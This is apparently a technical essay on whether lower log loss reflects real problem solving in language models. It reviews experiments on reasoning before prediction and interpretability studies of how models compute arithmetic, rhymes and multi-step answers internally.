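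Combined tasks usually emerged no earlier than the skills they were built from (54 of 76 comparisons), but in the other 22 comparisons the combined task came before at least one of those skills. This is decent support for the idea that models build on what they know, though exceptions were common. Liu and colleagues checked the models only about once every 20 billion tokens, so they could have missed the order of skills that emerged close together. Accuracy on many tasks that ended with reversing a word stayed near zero for the whole period, up to a trillion tokens.

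### Which steps stay unsolved

Rarity, missing steps and a lack of partial credit delay a solution by different amounts. If the time to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long, which a larger corpus can make up for. If a solution has several parts and none of them helps until all are in place, the search can grow exponentially with the number of parts. The parity models learned only the long form, even though they saw short examples three times as often as long ones.

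A model is therefore likely to learn to check whether a common lemma applies when textbooks work through its conditions line by line, especially if each condition rules out some of the other candidates. It is likely to keep hedging when papers cite a lemma without explanation and its fit only becomes clear at the end of a long calculation. More such citations may not help it much, but a modest number of proofs that show part of the calculation could give gradient descent a useful signal.

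## How much does reasoning first improve predictions of mathematical text?

Several groups have let models reason in writing before predicting a text, which ordinary pretraining doesn't allow, and measured how much the predictions improve. Their results roughly indicate how much predictions of real mathematics could still improve. This estimate may be too low because the models may reason badly, or too high because reasoning may also help them guess an author's wording.

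### Predicting the end of an equation

In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) built a test from 1,363 displayed equations in 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. A script cut each equation near the middle and hid the ending, which was 50 to 400 characters long. The model under test (the forecaster) read the previous 10,000 characters of the paper and the start of the equation, then wrote a forecast of the ending. A second model, the scorer, read the equation with the forecast filled in. It then saw the start of the equation again and gave a probability to each token of the true ending, which it could predict by copying the forecast if the forecast was right.

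Ranard calls the resulting improvement the lift. It is how much higher the log-probability of the true ending is, in nats per token, when the scorer reads the forecast than when it reads a control, which is a similar length of text from just before the equation.

One of the equations lists a family of polynomials, and the text is cut off partway through the third. GPT-5.5 completed the third polynomial and wrote the fourth almost exactly as it appears in the paper, for a lift of 0.085. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano began correctly but then repeated the third polynomial's pattern, and its forecast was 0.058 worse than the control.

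The table gives the average lifts with two scorers, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Kimi K2.6. Ranard's main score caps the loss on each token at 2 nats, and the last column gives the lift without the cap.

| Forecaster | Reasoning tokens | Lift, capped (Qwen / Kimi) | Lift, uncapped (Qwen / Kimi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 4,790 | 0.201 / 0.170 | 0.134 / 0.129 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 1,664 | 0.197 / 0.165 | 0.132 / 0.121 |
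| GPT-5.5, low effort | 466 | 0.191 / 0.158 | 0.117 / 0.107 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0 | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.073 / 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | about 284 | 0.184 / 0.153 | 0.106 / 0.103 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | 2,683 | 0.108 / 0.076 | −0.048 / −0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low effort | 376 | 0.080 / 0.049 | −0.089 / −0.058 |

More reasoning gave a higher average lift in every model family, but the returns diminished quickly. For GPT-5.5, the first 466 reasoning tokens raised the capped lift by about 0.025 nats per predicted token. High effort used ten times as many reasoning tokens as low effort and raised it by only about 0.010 more. Over a 50-token ending, that extra gain totals 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits, which is less than a model saves by ruling out four of eight lemmas.

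These results are averages over many equations, and comparisons on single equations are noisy. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, high effort beat medium effort on only 39% of the equations.

Ranard also looked at the 20% of equations on which GPT-5.5 gained least without reasoning. The advantage of high over low effort rose to 0.018 nats per token on these equations with both scorers. We would expect this if reasoning helps most where a quick guess fails. But the increase is suggestive at best, because Ranard noticed the pattern only after collecting half the data and the margin of error on these equations is 0.008.

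Reasoning made no measurable difference in longer passages that mix prose and equations. Ranard tested 661 such passages from 40 papers. Over the first 50 tokens, GPT-5.5's forecasts had a lift of 0.033 without reasoning and 0.035 with high effort, and the difference was well within the error. Over the first 400 tokens, the lift was only about 0.01 at every setting. This is probably because a long forecast drifts from the author's wording, and because the forecast helps less as the scorer reads more of the true passage.

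### Ruling out shortcuts

A forecast can help the scorer without predicting anything, for example by repeating the paper's notation or showing what kind of expression is likely to follow. Ranard therefore compared GPT-5.5's high-effort forecasts with several alternatives, using Qwen3-8B as the scorer and the capped score. The baseline is the same prompt without a forecast.

| What the scorer gets | Gain over no forecast |
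|---|---|
| Recent text, about as long as the forecast | 0.096 |
| Three times as much recent text | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuning on other papers, but no forecast | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The true ending itself | 0.569 |

The forecast improved the scorer's predictions about half as much as seeing the true ending did. The fine-tuned scorer is the hardest control to beat, because training can teach it any general trick for using the context that a prompt might exploit. Ranard could test it only on 220 equations from papers outside its training set. On those, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat it by 0.082, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not.

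This is good evidence that GPT-5.5's forecasts contain information about the particular ending, though they could also contain some priming. The controls don't separate deriving an equation from knowing how physicists usually typeset one, and Ranard acknowledges that either skill could explain the effect of extra reasoning.

### What the cap changes

The capped score limits the loss on each token to 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, so any token with a lower probability is scored as if it had 13.5%. Ranard introduced the cap because a few tokens dominated the uncapped average. When a forecast matches the true equation for several tokens, the scorer assigns a high probability to the forecast's next token. If the paper then has $A + B$ where the forecast has $B + A$, the loss is large even though the two expressions are equal.

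The cap is reasonable for judging forecasts, but it removes most of the penalty for false confidence, which is what makes hedging pay. Consider the eight lemmas again, with each citation as a single token. An even hedge has an ordinary loss of 2.08 nats, which the cap reduces to 2. A blind guess that puts 0.99 on one lemma has an ordinary expected loss of 5.73 nats. Under the cap its expected loss is

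$$\tfrac{1}{8}(0.01) + \tfrac{7}{8}(2) \approx 1.75 \text{ nats},$$

so the bluff now beats the honest hedge.

The uncapped column is therefore closer to what pretraining rewards. There, the scorer gave the true ending a lower probability with GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts than with the control, at every effort level. The scorer relied on forecasts that were often wrong, and it had not been trained in how much to rely on them. This is a real example of a method that lowers the loss only if the predictor accounts for how reliable the method is.

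For GPT-5.5, the measured gain from reasoning is larger without the cap. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, going from no reasoning to high effort gains 0.035 nats per token with the cap and 0.061 without it. With Kimi K2.6 as the scorer, the gains are 0.038 and 0.060. Over a 50-token ending, 0.061 nats per token adds up to 3 nats, or 4.4 bits, which makes the true ending about 21 times as likely. Perhaps reasoning mainly prevents the confident errors that the cap hides, but Ranard gives no margins of error for the uncapped differences.

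The cap also raises the share of its high-effort lift that GPT-5.5 gets without reasoning, from a little over half to about 80%.

### Reasoning before a short answer

Reasoning first should help more with predicting the final answer to a competition problem than the end of an equation, because the preceding lines often reveal part of the equation's ending but usually not the problem's answer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives some evidence of this from Qwen3-32B. When the model answered grade-school problems directly, it was about as uncertain about the next token as on Wikipedia text. Within written solutions to the same kind of problem, its uncertainty per token was about ten times lower than on Wikipedia.

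Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured what this does to the loss. They took problems from the MATH dataset, discarded the worked solutions and kept only the final answers. Then they trained small models to write a chain of thought $z$ after the question $q$, with the reward

$$R = \log \pi(a^* \mid q, z),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $a^*$ is the reference answer from the dataset. This is log loss with the sign reversed, applied only to the answer. The model can write whatever reasoning it likes, as long as the reference answer becomes more probable.

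They compared this with two alternatives. One was ordinary training to predict the answer directly, without reasoning. The other was reinforcement learning with a correctness reward (and a small extra reward for using the right answer format). For Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

| Training | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity | Loss per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 14% | 10% | 2.63 | 1.40 bits |
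| Reasoning, log-probability reward | 43% | 35% | 2.21 | 1.14 bits |
| Reasoning, correctness reward | 43% | 41% | 13.87 | 3.79 bits |

With the log-probability reward, reasoning tripled greedy success but lowered the loss by only 0.25 bits per answer token, or 18%. A small change like this is less odd than it looks. If there were eight equally plausible answers, raising an honest predictor's accuracy from 14% to 43% would lower its loss from 3 bits to 2.58, by the formula for a model that solves a step only some of the time. (The comparison is loose, since real answers can have several tokens and there is no fixed list of candidates.)

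The correctness reward also tripled success, but the loss rose to 2.7 times that of direct prediction. Raising the right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 barely increases this reward, although it greatly reduces log loss. So a model trained this way can learn to reason well and still assign near-certain probability to its answer when it is wrong.

When the two reasoning models sample their answers instead of decoding greedily, the model with the correctness reward loses little accuracy, because it usually puts most of its probability on one answer. The model with the log-probability reward drops from 43% to 35%, because it still hedges after reasoning and sampling sometimes picks a less likely answer.

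The losses in the table use a single chain of thought per question. Different chains can lead to different answers, and averaging the probabilities over many chains hedges by spreading probability across those answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged over 32 chains, the loss with the log-probability reward fell to 0.98 bits, 0.42 bits lower than with direct prediction.

The results were similar with Qwen 2.5 3B and on a second set of mathematics problems, DeepScaleR. In all four combinations of model and problem set, reasoning with the log-probability reward roughly tripled greedy success compared with direct prediction and lowered perplexity by 16% to 22%. The correctness reward led to a perplexity of at least 8 every time.

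The untrained Llama is a poor baseline because part of its loss is probably due to answer format. It had a perplexity of 67 and a success rate of 17%, even though it wrote about 327 tokens per chain. The grader required an exact match, and log loss likewise depends only on the probability of the reference answer as written, so a model that puts most of its probability on "0.5" has a high loss if the dataset has a fraction. Training teaches the expected form as well as better reasoning. Training for direct prediction also teaches the form, so it is the fairer baseline.

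### Long proofs

Reasoning first did not improve predictions when the target was a whole proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 theorems with written proofs and rewarded reasoning by the log-probability the model then assigned to the reference proof. Llama's chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting tokens, and its perplexity on the proofs ended at 3.04, the same as with direct prediction. Qwen's shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and its perplexity also matched direct prediction, at 2.77.

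The first part of the explanation is fairly well supported. In the untrained models, among chains for the same question, longer ones tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the reward initially favoured short chains. This happened on both MATH and the proofs. The chains became shorter early in training, but later recovered their length only on MATH.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference, without claiming a complete account:

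- Good long chains may take longer to learn, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred reasoning tokens helped. But in that case a penalty for short reasoning ought to have worked, and it didn't.
- A long proof may give the model time to reason internally while it processes the proof's own tokens. A short answer leaves little room for that.

Teacher forcing may be a related reason, because the earlier lines of a written proof already show the model much of the reasoning. A separate chain of thought can then help only at the few points where the proof makes a choice without showing the work, and that benefit is averaged over hundreds of other tokens. The chain may also find a valid proof that differs from the reference, which could make the prediction worse. On MATH, by contrast, the researchers had removed the steps and computed the loss only on the result.

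They tried several ways of keeping the reasoning alive:

- A penalty for moving away from the original model kept the chains longer, but the proofs became less probable.
- A penalty for chains below a threshold of 100 to 500 tokens had the same effect.
- A warm start first trained Llama to predict proofs that followed its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning then left chains of roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but the loss only matched direct prediction.

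Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe a contrary result from Tang and colleagues, whose 2025 method, JEPO, eventually did better than direct prediction on long answers. JEPO samples a group of reasoning chains and averages the probabilities they give to the reference answer before taking the logarithm. Suppose one chain gives the answer a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02. Averaging the two logarithms gives a loss of 2.84 bits, but taking the logarithm of the average probability gives only 1 bit. A chain can therefore commit to an approach that may fail, as long as other chains in the group cover the alternatives.

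The difference in results may not be due to the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO on the proofs, and Llama's chains shrank to 34 tokens while perplexity did not improve. Tang and colleagues had trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. So reasoning may well improve the prediction of long proofs, but learning to do it seems to take a lot of training, at least for small models.

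### Reasoning before a single token

A model can also reason before predicting individual tokens, given all the true text before them. In reinforcement pre-training, a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), a model writes a chain of thought and then predicts the next token. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on competition problems and their solutions, allowing up to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per prediction.

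They tested it on positions where the original model was uncertain, meaning its entropy exceeded one of three thresholds. Every "hard" position also counts as "medium" and "easy".

| Next-token accuracy | Easy (entropy above 0.5) | Medium (above 1.0) | Hard (above 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting at once | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
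| After reinforcement pre-training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model was good at solving mathematics problems, but when it reasoned about the next token, its prediction was almost always wrong. Rewording the instructions raised its accuracy to about 6% at best. The model had to learn to predict an author's next token, which is a different task from solving the author's problem.

After training, reasoning first raised accuracy by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points compared with predicting immediately. The gain in points was similar on easy and hard tokens, but relative to the original accuracy it doubled, from 8% on the easy set to 16% on the hard set. Some of the gain may come from extra training on similar text, which the model that predicted immediately did not have. Even with thousands of tokens of reasoning, the trained model got about three quarters of the hard tokens wrong. Many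 of these tokens are probably free choices of wording.

Both the reward and these figures measure accuracy, not log loss. RLP, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a few months later, uses log loss directly. For the true next token $x$, the reward for a chain of thought $c$ is

$$r(c) = \log p(x \mid \text{text}, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid \text{text}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of the model's own recent versions, predicting without a chain. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that the chain brings. If reasoning raises the right lemma from 1/8 to 1/2, it earns 2 bits. If it leads the model to favour the wrong lemma, and the right one falls to 1/64, it costs 3 bits.

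Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this reward, applied at one random position per document. The model's loss fell from 1.06 to 0.86 nats per token on a collection of reasoning problems, and from 1.77 to 1.50 on Wikipedia articles. These drops, 0.29 and 0.39 bits per token, are far larger than the differences between effort levels in Ranard's test.

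These results are weak evidence about reasoning, though, because they compare the trained model only with the model before training. RLP adjusts the network through its reasoning tokens, but the same network also makes the predictions, so its predictions without reasoning may have improved too. Measuring how much the chain of reasoning helps would require the trained model's loss with and without it. The larger drop on Wikipedia also calls for caution, because encyclopedia articles contain fewer steps to solve than reasoning problems do. The published results don't break down the loss by token difficulty, which might have settled the question.

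The comparison between RLP and reinforcement pre-training uses benchmark scores instead of loss. With matched computing budgets, RLP averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests, and reinforcement pre-training averaged 35.7%. With the same input text, the gap was much smaller, at 43.4% to 41.7%. A reward that measures how much a chain of reasoning helped may be easier to learn from than one that only marks a prediction right or wrong.

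Published examples from both methods contain a lot of reasoning that weighs possible continuations without working anything out. In one, the text so far ends with "go over some", and the model trained by Dong and colleagues considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", then which of these is usual in teaching materials. In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a news story about a school competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model reasons that the next words will probably give a detail such as the prize, and that the tone should stay neutral. Such reasoning can lower the loss by improving the hedge without solving anything, so the average gain from reasoning doesn't measure the gain from solving.

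Later work has extended these methods but has not answered this question. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for predicting the next segment of text instead of the next token. It reports benchmark gains of 4.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base when the method is used to continue pretraining. Like the comparison between RLP and its predecessor, this result is about test performance, not log loss.

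### Code

The closest evidence on code also measures correct answers. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on writing Python programs and fixing bugs. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning used more than 2,000 extra tokens per task on MBPP Pro, a set of programming problems, for a gain indistinguishable from chance. The gains were larger on HumanEval Pro, another set of programming problems, and on BugsInPy, a collection of bugs. Across four reasoning models, longer reasoning wasn't reliably associated with higher accuracy. Removing about half of the stored reasoning caused no significant loss of accuracy.

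In bug fixing, the models spent more of their reasoning on locating the fault and planning the repair, work that could single out one of five plausible fixes. But the tests measure whether a fix works, whereas log loss would measure how much probability the model gives to the programmer's fix, and that fix may only skip the bad input.

### Human moves in chess and Go

In board games, a program can reason by search before predicting a person's next move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players. They added a search through possible continuations, with a penalty for departing too far from the network's probabilities. The combination predicted human moves more accurately than the network alone and also played better.

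The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its simplest form, if $\tau(m)$ is the imitation network's probability for move $m$, $Q(m)$ is the move's value according to the search, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(m) \;\propto\; \tau(m)\, e^{Q(m)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the network gives each of two moves a probability of one half, and the search rates the first higher by exactly $\lambda$. The first move's probability rises to 73% and the second's falls to 27%, which still allows for a player who doesn't see that the first move is better.

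If the penalty is very strong, the search has no effect and the prediction is pure imitation. If it is very weak, nearly all the probability goes to the best move, and the log loss is huge whenever the player chooses another. The best penalty for predicting people depends on how often they find the best move, so it should be weaker for grandmasters than for beginners. The same trade-off applies to predicting proofs once the right lemma has been worked out, though published proofs presumably cite the wrong lemma much less often than chess players blunder.

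## Do trained models compute answers internally or weigh candidates?

Some researchers have tried to tell solving from better hedging by examining trained models' activations, the numbers a network computes between reading a text and predicting the next token.

### What would count as evidence

A model that solves a step should compute some quantity that the answer depends on and that the wording alone doesn't supply. If only one of the eight lemmas covers discontinuous functions, the quantity might be whether the function in the proof is continuous. The network should represent this quantity before it produces the answer, and changing the quantity should change the answer to the one that is correct for the new value.

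A model that hedges would weigh several lemmas at once, based on surface cues such as the topic, the notation or how often authors cite each one. Changing those cues would shift the weighting. But the model would have no representation of continuity that researchers could change to make it switch lemmas.

Researchers look for such quantities by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a fact from the activations. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations contain the fact, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation and seeing what happens to the output.

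In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used both methods on sums such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, their probes recovered the answer accurately only at the last token of the question, from layer 16 onwards. To intervene, they replaced one component's activation with its activation on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards that sum's answer.

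Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from units called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which, then tested these paths by intervening in the original model.

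One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but features for Texas became active and promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This meets the criteria for solving, at least for a two-step question. The model used a shortcut alongside the two steps, so both kinds of process can contribute to the same answer at once.

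### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

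The model held both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings because they rhyme with "grab it", which looks like weighing candidates. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, so the model was choosing earlier words to lead up to the ending, which is more demanding than weighing candidates. This is good evidence of planning but weaker evidence of solving, because a couplet has no single right ending.

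The same ability could still lower log loss on a human poem. A model with "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates can better predict the words leading up to either one, even if it doesn't determine which one the poet chose.

This kind of planning isn't universal. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet and found no planning. Features for the rhyming word, "habit", affected the output only at the final token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of different sizes and found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger.

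A medical example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to the choice among lemmas. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were the most important, but features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder.

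The model therefore represented two candidate diagnoses, and the one it weighted more heavily determined its answer. We can't tell how it arrived at that weighting. Pregnancy was the strongest input to the preeclampsia features and blood pressure the next strongest, which could reflect medical reasoning or a learned association between those words and the disease.

### Two rough answers that make an exact one

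Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add 36 and 59 in the way schoolchildren learn. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. (When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1.)

Either path alone would leave the model hedging. Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. Spreading probability evenly over these would give a loss of 3.3 bits. Two numbers below 100 have 20 possible sums that end in 5, so a hedge based only on the last digit would give a loss of 4.3 bits. But only 95 is in the range and ends in 5, so a model that combines both paths has almost no loss. In this example, weighing candidates amounts to solving the problem once the paths together are precise enough to leave one candidate.

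The model uses the same rule for the last digit in ordinary text. In one passage, a list of scientific references ends with volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model must predict the year. Lindsey and colleagues found the features for adding 6 and 9 active there, because the volume number ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, ends in 9. The model predicted 1995. When they swapped in the features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. A model that relied only on the neighbouring references, which date from 1995 and 1996, could have hedged between those years, but this one calculated the last digit, even though few human readers would notice that the passage involved any arithmetic.

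### Many heuristics or one procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar mixture in four models that had only been pretrained: two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do most of the arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. For example, one activated on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers' algorithm matched 91% of the important neurons to some rule.

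No single rule gives the answer. The rules' scores for each possible answer $r$ add up before softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

$$P(r) \;\propto\; e^{\,s_1(r) + s_2(r) + \cdots + s_n(r)},$$

where $s_i(r)$ is the amount that rule $i$ adds to the score of $r$. Suppose that 1,000 answers start out equal and that each rule adds 1 to the score of the right answer and nothing to the others. With five rules, the right answer has a probability of about 13%. With ten, it has 96%. (In a real network, wrong answers share some of the added score, so the right one needs more support.)

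The researchers tested this account by disabling neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to a particular sum did much more damage than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply. On average, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

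Log-loss training suits this mechanism because a rule that identifies the answer's range or its last digit lowers the loss by itself. Addition therefore gives partial credit, unlike parity. Pythia checkpoints are consistent with this. The final set of rules built up gradually, and the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest checkpoint studied.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds around as it rises. Addition on a helix works partly like addition on a clock face, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In the model the paper examines most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fits the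 activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

These accounts may describe different parts of the same process. A neuron that takes input from a helix could respond to a range of sums or to a particular last digit, so it would look like a narrow rule. Nikankin and colleagues treat the wave-like number features found earlier as part of a larger set of heuristics. Under either account, the models use calculated properties of the answer rather than simply weighing the numbers that tend to follow "226 − 68 =" in text.

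### Hidden steps in longer problems

In a problem longer than a two-number sum, a model also has to work out which quantities matter. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic grade-school word problems, which let them control what the models had seen. Using probes, they could identify which quantities a solution would need before the model began to write it. This suggests that the model plans its solution rather than just choosing whichever calculation looks plausible next, but probes alone can't show that it uses the plan.

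Later work has added interventions on much larger models. Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers could then swap one of these internal words for another and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. These examples are from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

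| Task | Internal swap | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night" | Fight to light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
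| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The last two rows show why probing isn't enough. The word "Spanish" appeared inside the model in both tasks, but the model's answer depended on it only in the question about the author.

Swapping the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step factual questions produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the internal word "spider" might simply carry the answer "8" with it, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer. The middle-step swap took effect at an earlier layer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the middle step. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 reached 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers before writing anything. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report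 an improved lens that finds such middle steps more reliably.

The experiment most relevant to log loss removed the strongest of these internal words, except those the model was about to output, while the model predicted text similar to its pretraining data. The heaviest version of the removal cut accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. It changed far fewer predictions on ordinary text, and some of those had depended on something the model had inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the inference, the model went back to hedging, writing a plausible continuation that reflected general expectations about such texts.

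This supports the idea that one model solves at some tokens and relies on more routine processing at most others. The routine predictions aren't necessarily all hedges, since the model could also still do one-step factual recall after the treatment. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

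### Searching with many candidates at once

Holding several candidates can also be part of a correct method. In the experiment with hidden bits, for example, the best predictor may have to track many possible starting rows until the visible cells rule them out. Research on continuous chain of thought gives a more explicit example. At each step, the model feeds an internal vector back in as the next input, rather than committing to a word as it would in an ordinary chain of thought. A single vector can combine several possibilities.

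*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studies this on directed graphs, which are points joined by one-way links. The model is given a starting point and two destinations, and has to determine which destination is reachable from the start. The first continuous thought can represent every point one link from the start, the next can add those two links away, and so on. Once the search has gone far enough, the model checks which destination is among the points reached.

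The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can do this in $D$ steps, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, roughly the greatest number of links separating two points. For fixed-depth transformers that write ordinary reasoning, the best known result needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points. With 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that is 10 steps versus about a million. Nobody has proved that ordinary reasoning needs that many, so the real advantage may be smaller. Trained models did develop the combined states that the proof uses, and *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces them.

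Such a model holds many candidate paths until the end, but it isn't hedging about the answer. Each step follows links in the graph, and the last one determines which destination is right. So we can conclude little from finding several candidates inside a model until we know what later layers or steps do with them.

Ordinary language models seem to settle on one candidate early in some cases and keep several in others. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to one country or the other. But when the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty, which looks much more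 like hedging around a rough estimate.

### How far the findings reach

Researchers chose most of the clearest examples because their tools worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of the mechanism. Their results show that models sometimes compute answers internally, but not how often. On the unexplained prompts, the model might hedge more, or it might solve the problem in a form the tools can't read.

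The smaller models are easier to study, but results from them may not hold for current ones. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Failing to find planning in a model with two billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that the newest systems don't plan.

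Complete explanations have also proved difficult. Lindsey's update, from December 2026, describes the shift by Anthropic's interpretability team from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards safety work with nearer-term uses. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, the neuron-by-neuron approach that Nikankin and colleagues took could work for harder problems than arithmetic. They warn, though, that people defined the categories of rule, and a network's real divisions may be different.

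Some of the Claude models' internal reasoning may not come from learning to predict text, because the models had all gone through post-training, which for such models usually includes reinforcement learning. Lindsey and colleagues show that this stage can change how a model responds. Without its usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a guess about an unknown name. In the chat format, it declined to answer. Features for being unable to answer were active by default in that format, and when the researchers suppressed them by activating features for known answers, the model again named a seemingly random sport.

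Rhyming seems to depend on later training too. In *What's the plan?* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed better than Llama and Qwen models that had only been pretrained. There is stronger evidence that pretraining produces the arithmetic heuristics, since Nikankin and colleagues found them in pretrained models and tracked their development during Pythia's pretraining. Similar swaps in checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of a model's ability to carry out longer chains of internal steps came from learning to predict text.

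## Does a lower loss mean that a model solves more problems?

Log loss depends on how much probability a model assigns to the right answer. A person who asks a question usually gets only one answer, so success also depends on how the model picks that answer. As a result, one model can solve a problem that another model with the same loss on it gets wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of six wrong answers a probability of 0.1. Its loss is 1.32 bits. If it samples one answer, it is right 40% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, called a greedy choice, it is right every time. A majority vote draws several samples and keeps the most common answer. With ties broken at random, a vote of three samples is right 47% of the time and a vote of five is right 60% of the time, while a vote of 100 is wrong less than once in 5,000 tries.

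Now suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and the right one still has 0.4. The loss is still 1.32 bits, and a single sample is still right 40% of the time. But the greedy choice is always wrong, and adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

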